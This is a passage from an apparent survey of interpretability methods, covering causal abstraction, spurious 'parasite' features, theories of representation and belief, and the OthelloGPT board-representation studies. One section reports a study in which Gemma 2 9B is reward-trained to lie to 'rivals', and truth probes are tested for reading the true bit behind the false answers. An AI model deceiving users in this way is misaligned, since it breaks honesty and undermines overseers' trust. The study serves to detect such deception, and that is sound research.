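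Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't faulty just because part of it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. In the running network, changing the input from 0,0 to 0,1 moves the first two hidden units from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Half of that change is along h1 + h2, which later layers use, and half is along h1 − h2, which they ignore. Real differences between inputs can therefore have both components, so an ignored component doesn't by itself show that an intervention is faulty. Swapping c and d together, each with its full value from the source, is a more revealing test. This swap has no effect, so the apparent effect must come from mixing the two units.

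Even a genuine effect may fit several algorithms. In a 2025 paper separate from their work on random networks, Méloux and others showed that many algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces of it. In the running example, h1 and h2 together score 100 per cent for whether the first pair matches. They also score 100 per cent for a variable with three values (match, first larger, second larger) in an algorithm that later treats the last two alike. These two algorithms are compatible and differ only in detail, but they show that a perfect score can't establish that an algorithm is the only one that fits, or that the network uses every distinction in it.

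Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a more general form of Makelov's illusion. One direction separates inputs into two groups, and a causally unrelated direction steers the output. Neither has to be dormant or disconnected. A linear map can join the two, so that a swap turns the difference between the groups into a change in the output. The result looks like a variable that the network computes from its input and uses to produce its answer.

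They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2 · δ_disc).

Along the separating direction, the groups lie at least δ_disc on either side of zero, and activations within a group differ by at most ε_spread. Along the steering direction, the output switches once an activation passes δ_steer on either side of zero. Ordinary activations lie within ε_max of zero and at least ε_gap from these thresholds. The map has to stretch the difference between groups, which is at least 2 · δ_disc, into a shift of ε_max + δ_steer, enough to move any ordinary activation past the threshold on the other side. The same stretching must keep differences within a group below ε_gap, so that they don't change the output. When the inequality holds, both are possible. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

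*Parasite Features* also reports finding such maps in two language models. The maps rotated the activations and applied a further linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates, and the researchers then swapped one of those two. In Pythia 1B, they tested a deliberately absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so that "the woman" would be followed by "are". Neither English nor a competent model of it works this way, yet the swaps strongly affected the verb in new sentences. Rotations alone also had some effect, but less consistently.

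The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had proposed this variable in a benchmark for interpretability methods. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly richer maps seemed to succeed.

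To check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Prompts with a carry lay apart from those without, but both groups were within a single band where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by 10 only when they moved a prompt out of this band, perpendicular to the line between the two groups. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced their own verb form. A simple test, like the one for units c and d, would be to swap both coordinates between the carry and no-carry groups. The answer should stay the same, because the swap would only move a prompt to where the other group already lies.

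Removing the plane from the model's activations lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. The model can therefore add almost as well without the plane, though other components could have compensated for the loss. The evidence for calling this feature parasitic is good but depends on these checks. A carry and a tens digit are less clearly unrelated than gender and verb number, and the paper defines "causally unrelated" only informally.

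### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and still defend causal abstraction as an account of implementation, because they take causal explanation to be about manipulation and control. With a map of the kind the theorem provides, we can intervene on the network to get any result that the algorithm predicts, and we can change one variable while leaving the others as they were. For someone who wants only this kind of control, the map has no defect, however contrived it looks. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older results showing that any system that controls its environment well must contain a model of it. Philosophers usually welcome those results, although they also leave open how complicated the mapping to the model might be.

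Critics could rule out contrived maps by requiring "natural" ones, or by first deciding on other grounds what the network's parts represent. Geiger and colleagues answer that either requirement would need a justification beyond causal control. They prefer to keep the minimal notion of implementation and accept that some true claims of implementation don't explain much.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with another circuit that solves the same task. It computes whether the first pair matches (M1), and separately computes the final answer (S) directly from all four inputs. It has no component for whether the second pair matches (M2). But M2 is true exactly when M1 and S agree, so a map can define M2 that way, and the circuit then counts as running the pair-by-pair algorithm. Changing M1 while keeping M2 fixed requires setting the first component and also replacing the rule that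 computes the answer. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that the circuit does implement the algorithm in the minimal sense.

The choice of map matters because researchers almost never want only to explain a fixed list of behaviours in one system at one time. They observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do elsewhere. They may also want to predict what it will learn from further training. The task itself is often open-ended, so no list of examples covers it. An explanation has to predict well in all these respects.

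Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, then the child should be able to do the task with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails, the variable for the second pair at best represented whether the faces were the same. Geiger and colleagues expect such predictions to succeed only if the map picks out states that the system itself uses, so that new inputs set them to the right values. Linear maps are a reasonable guess for neural networks, but the right class of maps may vary with the system and the task.

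The running network shows how new inputs can distinguish between algorithms. Comparing x1 with x2 and comparing x1 with x3 lead to the same answers on all sixteen binary inputs, but to different answers on the input 3,5,7,7. The pair-by-pair algorithm predicts "different" because the first pair differs and the second matches. The rival algorithm predicts "same" because 3 differs from 7 and 5 differs from 7. The network outputs 0.02, which means "different". The map that gave the rival a perfect score can't be used here because it has no entry for this input.

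Even the correct algorithm, which the network's designers had in mind, describes the network on only some inputs. On 0,200,0,1 both pairs differ, so the answer should be "same", but the network outputs 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "different". It makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which located variables in language models with linear maps and used those variables to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. One such task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers. An altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars, which shouldn't matter to a model that has learned the comparison. The variables helped to predict the model's behaviour on variants where other methods of prediction could fail. Roughly, the model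 answered correctly when it applied the algorithm it already used to the new input.

### How far prediction answers the theorem

The theorem's map amounts to a lookup table, so testing a map's predictions on new inputs is a good response to the theorem. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. In their main test on language models, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they used entirely different names, the reversible network failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still matched perfectly, and rotations did reasonably well. Their main text reports only that maps fail to generalise to new names, but the appendix shows that this happened in the random model. The apparent algorithm in the random model seems to have depended on particular names.

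Testing on a random held-back part of the data isn't enough, because new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem in this experiment. Even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the maps for the algorithm that stores the first object, but for the other algorithms, training found maps that worked on new examples of the same kind. Geiger and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that such networks could not learn the maps.

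Successful prediction does not always single out one algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the flexible maps fitted both algorithms on new inputs, although each network had learned to use only one. Those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data, and inputs that differed more might have separated the two algorithms. Parasite features could pass even that test. If a model always separates masculine from feminine subjects, and a certain direction always affects verb number, a map that joins them may work in any sentence. The absurd agreement rule is easy to reject because it wrongly predicts the model's ordinary behaviour. The carry algorithm is harder to reject because it predicts correct sums, as any good algorithm for addition would. Rejecting it takes evidence about what the model uses in ordinary runs.

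Knowing which algorithm a network runs may not be enough to predict what it can learn next. An earlier example replaced h1 and h2 with two units that still show whether the first pair matches but not which member is larger. Both networks run the pair-by-pair algorithm, but they carry it out with different units. As a result, if an engineer froze the first hidden layer and retrained the rest to say which member of the first pair is larger, only the original network could learn this.

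The reply by Geiger and colleagues therefore leaves the theorem standing and changes what researchers need to show. They don't say how much prediction is enough, or how to recognise in advance the states that a system works with. But their standard does rule out treating a high IIA as sufficient evidence, and it makes several choices part of the claim itself. Besides the variable, the site and the inputs, researchers should state before the test:

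- which class of maps they will search, how complex the maps may be, and why the network might store information in that form
- which other algorithm with the same answers they will test using the same maps, and how the same search does on a network with random weights
- how the final test inputs will differ from those used to fit the map, for example in their names, numbers or wording
- what should happen when they remove the site, or swap a larger site that contains it
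- on which new inputs, or after what further training, the algorithm predicts something that its rival does not

For the running network, such a claim could read: "A linear map fitted only to zeros and ones will pick out h1 + h2 as the direction for whether the first pair matches. On whole numbers from 0 to 100, swaps along this direction will have the effects that pair-by-pair comparison predicts. Removing h1 − h2 will change no answers, and on 3,5,7,7 the network will answer 'different'."

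## From what is encoded to what the model represents, knows or believes

Researchers who say that a site "represents" a property often mean that the site can be wrong about it. That is a stronger claim than saying that the network uses information at the site, or even that the site holds a variable in the network's algorithm. A map that shows a nonexistent street is wrong, whereas smoke without fire isn't mistaken about anything. Claims that a model "knows" or "believes" something are stronger still, because they describe the whole system rather than a site within it. Probes and interventions don't automatically provide the evidence for either kind of claim.

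### How a state can be wrong

In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske defined information strictly. A state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that such information can't be false. For example, a state can't carry the information that a face is in view when no face is. So if representing something were the same as carrying information about it in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

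Mutual information allows exceptions, but it doesn't determine which cases are errors. Suppose we show an image network 100 pictures. One unit is active for all 50 pictures of faces and for 10 pictures of electrical sockets that look like faces, and inactive for the other 40. The unit carries 0.61 bits about whether a picture shows a face, and 0.97 bits about whether it shows a face or a face-like socket. The data therefore fit the description "detects faces or face-like sockets", with no mistakes, better than the more natural "detects faces", with ten mistakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Whenever a state seems to misfire, we can remove the error by redescribing its content as "the intended thing or whatever else sets it off". The same problem arises in the dispute over whether activity in a frog's brain represents "food" or "small moving thing".

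The proposed solutions all add something to the statistics. Dretske added a learning period, and held that a state represents what it carries information about by the end of that period. If the training pictures included faces and landscapes but no sockets, the unit was active only for faces during training, so its later response to a socket counts as an error. But the unit would also have responded to a socket during training if there had been one, so it is debatable whether its activity ever indicated faces alone.

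Jerry Fodor looked instead at how the responses depend on one another. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think of a zebra, but only because real zebras do. By this standard, the unit represents faces if it responds to sockets only because it responds to faces, and not the other way round. One could test this by retraining the unit to ignore sockets and checking whether it still responds to faces, then doing the reverse. The result might be inconclusive, because both responses could depend on the same weights.

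On teleosemantic theories, the content of a state depends on its function, which in animals comes from natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a network's states functions too, since it preserves weights that reduce prediction error. If the training pictures included sockets labelled "no face", responding to sockets increased the error, so that response counts as a malfunction. If the pictures included no sockets, a detector of faces alone would have done as well as a detector of faces or sockets, so training gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

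### Three criteria and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these philosophical ideas into three testable criteria for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The criteria are that the pattern carries information about the property, that the system uses that information to perform a task, and that an individual activation vector could misrepresent the property. A task here is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

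Harding's example is a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that some component of BERT represents parts of speech, and that this component misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

A successful probe for parts of speech would meet the information criterion. To test for use, Harding proposes an "ablate" intervention, a, that makes probes less certain about the property. If h is the activation vector, then

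H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for how the later layers read the property. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. The system uses the information if its output then gets worse in an expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing grammatical number changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was probably using number. If the model switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", the output may be worse, but the change isn't evidence that it used number.

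The test for misrepresentation is a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the truth:

D(p, g(a(h))) < D(p, g(h)),

where p gives the true label and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction is from it. Other properties must again stay almost the same. If moving "waltzes" towards "noun" makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, the original vector misrepresented the word.

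We can apply Harding's test to the four-input network by adding a fault that delivers x2 as 0 whatever its true value. When the true digits are 0,1,0,0, the units h1 and h2 are both 0 and the network wrongly outputs "same". Setting h2 to 1 changes the output to "different", so by this test the two units misrepresented the first pair. They were accurate about the digits that reached them, and count as wrong only because we defined the task by the true digits. Harding notes that under some theories this is not misrepresentation, because the cause of the failure lies outside the system.

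No experiment can check every plausible probe or control for every other property, so Harding treats the definitions as ideals that experiments approximate. Researchers can train several probes, control for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. A "correct" intervention needs particular care because it may change the answer directly, rather than by correcting how BERT represents the word. If the direction for "noun" overlapped with one for "grammatical", the intervention would make BERT accept the sentence whether or not BERT had misclassified "waltzes". Researchers could test for this by correcting a word's label in a sentence that is ungrammatical for some other reason, and BERT should still reject that sentence.

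### Is the standard too narrow?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of Harding's account but objects to defining representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps someone get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also between any two other points. If we say only that the map represents the streets for the first journey, we don't explain why it helps with the others.

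Yetman's alternative has four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances.

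An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick shows the kind of behaviour Yetman has in mind. They gave the language model GPT-3 sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and tested it on colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. To check that the model wasn't just recalling memorised pairs, they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent on this version, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the names at random. The model seems to use the structure of the colour space, though a behavioural test can't show which internal state carries that structure.

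Yetman's objection is a good reason to test a state on several tasks, but Harding's criteria already allow this. A researcher could apply them to one task at a time and report the tasks on which the state meets them. For a language model, this may be safer than assuming that a state found in one task has the same role in others.

Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because correct representations should help to explain a system's successes, and incorrect ones its failures. But whether a representation leads to success depends on what the system does with it. A driver who systematically misreads an accurate map will keep getting lost, and one who stays on the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly.

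This argument counts against Harding's test more than against the criterion. Correcting the side streets wouldn't help a driver who uses only highways, so by the test the map doesn't misrepresent them for that task, which seems wrong. But the criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and a map with wrong side streets meets it. Dropping the criterion also creates a problem, because Yetman's conditions don't determine whether the face detector makes a mistake when it responds to a socket. The detector carries information about faces and about the broader category "faces or sockets", and a system could base robust behaviour on either, so the conditions might attribute both contents to it.

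In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that several accounts of how representation first arises assume what they are meant to explain. On Dretske's account, for example, a state comes to represent something when the system learns to use it as an indicator. According to Wu, this learning presupposes a system already organised to use states in that way. Wu finds the same problem in several other theories, including teleosemantics, and doesn't offer a replacement.

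Explaining a network's representations by its training only partly avoids the problem. Gradient descent can reduce prediction error in a network that represents nothing, but the error is measured against labels or text written by people, who already represent faces and much else. The explanation therefore relies on their representations, even if it doesn't presuppose any in the network. This matters more for theories that derive a state's content from training than for Harding's tests, which apply to a trained network whatever its history.

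Wu also sets a stricter standard for error. A mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. The faulty four-input network wouldn't meet this standard, because nothing in it detects the mismatch.

### From a part of the model to the whole

Harding's criteria apply to parts of a network, whereas "the model knows this is false" describes the whole system's attitude to a complete proposition. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for describing AI systems in terms of such attitudes, including belief and desire. A probe can find a proposition without identifying the attitude. If a probe finds "Paris is in Italy" in a model's activations, the model may treat the statement as true, or it may only represent it as what a character in a story thinks.

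Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed standards for deciding when an internal state of a language model is a belief. As Yetman summarises them, the state must carry information about truth and meet four conditions. Roughly, it should track which statements are true (accuracy), not mark both a statement and its negation as true (coherence), and work the same way across subjects (uniformity). The model should also use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine what it writes (use).

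These conditions are demanding because a belief affects more than the answer to one question. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella, close the window and expect wet pavements. Language models sometimes lack such connections. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles a statement of the form "A is B" but fails on "B is A". Testing a probe only on statements of the first form would not reveal this failure.

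A belief should also combine with desires to guide action. How much internal evidence matters depends on one's theory of belief. For interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, and its internal states aren't directly relevant. For representationalists, a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role, so probes and interventions are central evidence.

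Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations, but that it is unclear whether they have stable dispositions to act, which belief and desire require. They consider the models' sensitivity to wording the most serious difficulty, since a small change to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent answers are lies. The second reply makes a claim about belief hard to refute from behaviour, because any answer that conflicts with the supposed belief can count as a lie. To test such a claim, researchers need a way to identify the belief without relying on the model's answers.

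Beliefs should also respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. This seems to exclude language models, whose weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models adapt to information in the prompt. The activations that change in response could then count as beliefs, even if the fixed weights don't. Researchers could test this by giving a model evidence against something it learned in training and checking whether the supposed belief state and the model's answers change together. The evidence should vary in quality, since a model that accepted every statement in its prompt would be copying instead of weighing evidence.

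We usually expect people to be able to report what they know, but a system can use information that it can't report. The four-input network uses information about whether the first pair matches, although its single output gives only the final comparison. Reports are easier to test in language models because they can answer questions about many things. But a model may give a correct report by rereading the prompt, and a false report doesn't show that it lacks the information.

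A model can "know" something only if it is true, so testing a claim about what a model knows requires checking the facts as well as the model. Yetman takes this as a further argument against the misrepresentation criterion, because knowledge is representational but can't be false. However, the same kind of state could have been a false belief if the facts had been different, and Harding requires only that such an error be possible.

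### Truth probes and a model that answers falsely

Developers would like to detect when a model gives a false answer despite having the correct information, and linear probes for truth are one proposed method. Jayabahu's preprint *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma 2 9B for giving allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. Each prompt assigned two random letters to the answers, so no letter always meant 1. After training, the model answered every rival falsely and at least 99.8 per cent of allies truthfully.

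Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random case with a bit of 1 above a random case with a bit of 0, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A probe that Jayabahu trained only on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 on conversations with rivals, at the model's last layer. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the task requires, so the probe could have learned to track either. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer orders the cases backwards. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The training cases can't distinguish the two possible contents, as with a face detector trained without any sockets.

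A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test cases, so the bit was linearly readable even when the model answered falsely. This probe had about twice as many training examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from including rivals. It also needed labelled examples of false answers, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught answering falsely.

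Since the prompt states the bit, the probe might only be reading a retained copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a probe on Gemma was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying in the second version. However, Jayabahu could not use reward to train a model to deceive reliably in that version, so the clearest result still comes from stated bits.

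Jayabahu tested whether the better probe's direction affected the answers by adding it to the activations in two models, the reward-trained one and a version of Gemma that had only been told to deceive rivals. Small additions, up to 8.6 per cent of the activation vector's typical length, had no clear effect. The reward-trained model still answered every rival falsely, and the other model's rate of truthful answers stayed between 21 and 23 per cent.

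This does not show that the models ignore the bit, because a model that always gives allies the bit and rivals its opposite must use it somewhere. Replacing the whole activation vector also flipped the answers every time, though this changes everything else at the site too. Removing the probe's direction did not change behaviour, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly, so the removal had not erased the bit.

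Larger additions did affect the model that had been told to deceive, but the direction that was better for reading the truth gave less control over the answer. When the true bit was 1, the model told rivals the truth 42 per cent of the time without steering. Steering along the better probe's direction varied this rate from 37 to 52 per cent, while steering along the direction from the probe trained only on allies varied it from 16 to 93 per cent.

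If later layers read the bit from this direction and reversed it for rivals, a push towards 1 should make the model answer 0 more often. The model instead answered 1 more often, at least until the largest dose, so the push seems more likely to have acted on the answer itself. Jayabahu is more cautious, because adding the same vector on every trial can't identify the mechanism.

The table compares the results for the reward-trained model with the standards for belief.

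| Standard | Evidence from the game |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe trained on both groups put all the test cases in the right order |
| Coherence | Not tested, since each prompt concerns a single bit |
| Uniformity | Poor: the direction for stated bits scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, although new probes reached 1.000 |
| Use | The answers depend on the bit, but the role of the probe's direction is unclear |
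| Sensitivity to evidence | The answers follow the bit in the prompt, but no prompt contained conflicting evidence |
| Availability for report | The model gives the bit to allies and its opposite to rivals |

Jayabahu claims only that the bit is recoverable, not that the model believes it. The results support a slightly stronger claim, that the model's false answers depend on the true bit, but they don't show that the model knows those answers are false. The probe recovers the bit, and a simple rule that reverses the bit for rivals would produce the same answers without representing any of them as false.

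Jayabahu also examined probes trained to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive, a method other researchers have used to detect deception. Models sometimes disobeyed the instruction to deceive, so Jayabahu could check whether such a probe tracked the false answers or only the instruction. Jayabahu held out one wording of the instructions at a time, and two of the five wordings gave enough cases of both obedience and disobedience. At the last layer, the probes scored 0.607 on one of these wordings and 0.080 on the other at distinguishing false answers from truthful ones.

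## One claim examined from start to finish: the board inside a network trained on Othello

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a network trained on the board game Othello as the best-known evidence that a model which only predicts sequences can track the world those sequences describe. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change the owner of several squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

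In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from such lists. It saw only sequences of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and was never shown the rules or a board. They claimed that the network represents the board, that it uses this representation to predict legal moves, and that the representation is non-linear.

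In this refutable claim, the variable is the state of each square (black, white or empty) and the inputs are legal games. The site is the activation vector at the latest move, the readers are small non-linear networks, and the behaviour is which moves the Othello network ranks highest. The rival hypothesis is that the Othello network relies on correlations between moves and doesn't track the board.

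### The first evidence

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, the second's 5.17 per cent, and an untrained network's 93.29 per cent. To check for memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent. This rules out memorising whole games as the explanation, but not subtler correlations between moves.

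Any site that preserves the moves also contains the board, so it is more useful to ask what can read the board from that site. Li and colleagues trained linear and non-linear probes to predict the state of every square, and the table shows the range of the probes' error rates across the eight layers. For comparison, always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Linear probes | Non-linear probes |
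|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the low error rates of the non-linear probes could mislead. A probe might learn the rules of Othello in its own training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and work out a board that the network doesn't represent. The untrained network partly answers this objection, because it also preserves some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of its squares wrong. But the trained network might hold the moves in a form that is easier to use, so the probe results alone couldn't settle how much of the board the probes were computing themselves.

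### Black or white, mine or yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the version of the same network trained on random games, but changed the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by its colour. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75.0 per cent with the old ones. Non-linear probes had reached 98.7 per cent with the old labels, slightly less than the linear probes did with the new ones.

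A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Whether the disc is mine (1) or yours (−1) is then

m = c · p, and therefore c = m · p.

Suppose a layer has one direction for m and another for p. To get the colour, a probe has to multiply the two, which means checking whether they match. A linear probe can't do that, as with x1 and x2 in the four-input network, but a probe with a hidden layer can, so the non-linear probes succeeded.

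This account also predicts roughly how badly the old linear probes should do. A linear probe can easily read whether a square is occupied, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. About 47 per cent of squares are occupied. A probe that identified those perfectly and guessed their colours would be wrong on half of them, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The probes on the trained networks had error rates of 20 to 24 per cent.

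Li and colleagues' conclusion that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way" depended on the labels they had chosen, since the same activations linearly encode a closely related variable. Labelling pieces as "mine" or "yours" also suits the game better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players and the network can use one set of weights for both. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits this encoding.

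Two details limit the result slightly. Nanda and colleagues' baseline, a probe on an untrained network, scored 34 to 37 per cent, which is too low to be a fair comparison because guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game scored 61.8 per cent. They also used whether the move number was odd or even to decide which player's pieces counted as "mine", which gives the wrong player after someone has had to skip a turn.

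### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the encoded board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the non-linear probe classified the square differently. They repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end. In one example, the next layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, so a single edit would probably have failed. Editing only the deepest layers didn't work well either. They suggest that the network then had too little computation left to work out the new moves, as one would expect if later layers derive the moves from the board.

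They tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Without the edit, the average was 2.68 errors on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. With the edit, it fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Errors come in pairs, because the list of top-ranked moves is as long as the list of legal moves, so every illegal move included leaves out a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the network ranked exactly the right moves highest on at least 94 per cent of the reachable boards. It did so on at least 97 per cent of the unreachable boards, none of which can have appeared in training.

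Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a multiple of the linear probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. The errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

The edit is unlikely to act directly on the output, as a vector added in steering may, because the predictions are so specific. Whether a disc on E6 makes some other move legal depends on the discs around it. A vector that only promoted certain moves would promote the same ones in every position, so it couldn't produce the right set on a thousand different boards. The later layers must combine the edited square with information about the others. The predicted moves also match the edited board even though it differs from the real game, which is necessary evidence for saying that the network represents the board. Swapping activations between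 real games would still be a useful test, since both studies built their edits from probes and changed only one square at a time.

### One board or many local rules

The edits show that the network's internal board affects the moves it predicts, but not how the network computes the board or gets from the board to the moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update the board after each move, as a person would, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

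Researchers understand part of how the network constructs the board well. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares the players have used, and their output points almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty" (an average cosine similarity of −0.86). A linear probe identifies empty squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads and 98.9 per cent after them. The network takes several more layers to work out who owns the occupied squares. It also linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc brought the predictions closer to the moves that would be legal without the flip, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49.

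If the network always derived its moves from the board, it should compute the board in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the logit lens ranked the legal moves highest. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes ready before the board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90 per cent of the squares, or only the squares that make the current moves legal. The probes are less accurate late in the game, which may explain some of the delay. But a shortcut is plausible, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move when few are left. Editing the board late in the game still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and something simpler.

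Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the rules that individual neurons follow. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, they describe a neuron in an early layer, first identified in 2024, with roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only these squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapped lines and apply it everywhere. It also doesn't check who held B4 and C4, or whether there is a disc on D4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to outweigh it when it is.

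Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In the layer they number 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of the well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

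They also tested whether the neurons played the roles the trees assigned them. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, and silenced the neurons that should respond to the first. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when only the first pattern was on the board and 0.031 when only the second was. It fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 5.8 per cent of positions with only the first pattern and 1.5 per cent of those with only the second. The abstract reports a "5-10 fold" difference, which holds only for some of the measures and only when squares near the centre are excluded. Silencing the neurons has more effect when their own pattern is present, but the network can usually still predict the move without them.

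These results are sometimes taken to show that the network has a collection of local rules instead of a model of the board, but they are compatible with its having both. Whether the moves depend on an intermediate board is a separate question from whether the steps before and after it are compact or made of many separate rules. The trees for move-selecting neurons take the board as their input, and they worked about as well when Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with the probes' readings. Local rules are also a correct way to get from the board to the legal moves. A move in Othello is legal if any one of eight lines from the square traps the opponent's discs, so a network could check every such pattern separately and still be reading a single board.

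How the network builds the board is less certain. The neuron for A4 suggests that the network uses many overlapping rules of thumb, but Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of broader circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit their trees. The rule-finding work has tested only fragments of a procedure for updating the board, which doesn't meet the standard Geiger and colleagues set for saying that a network implements an algorithm.

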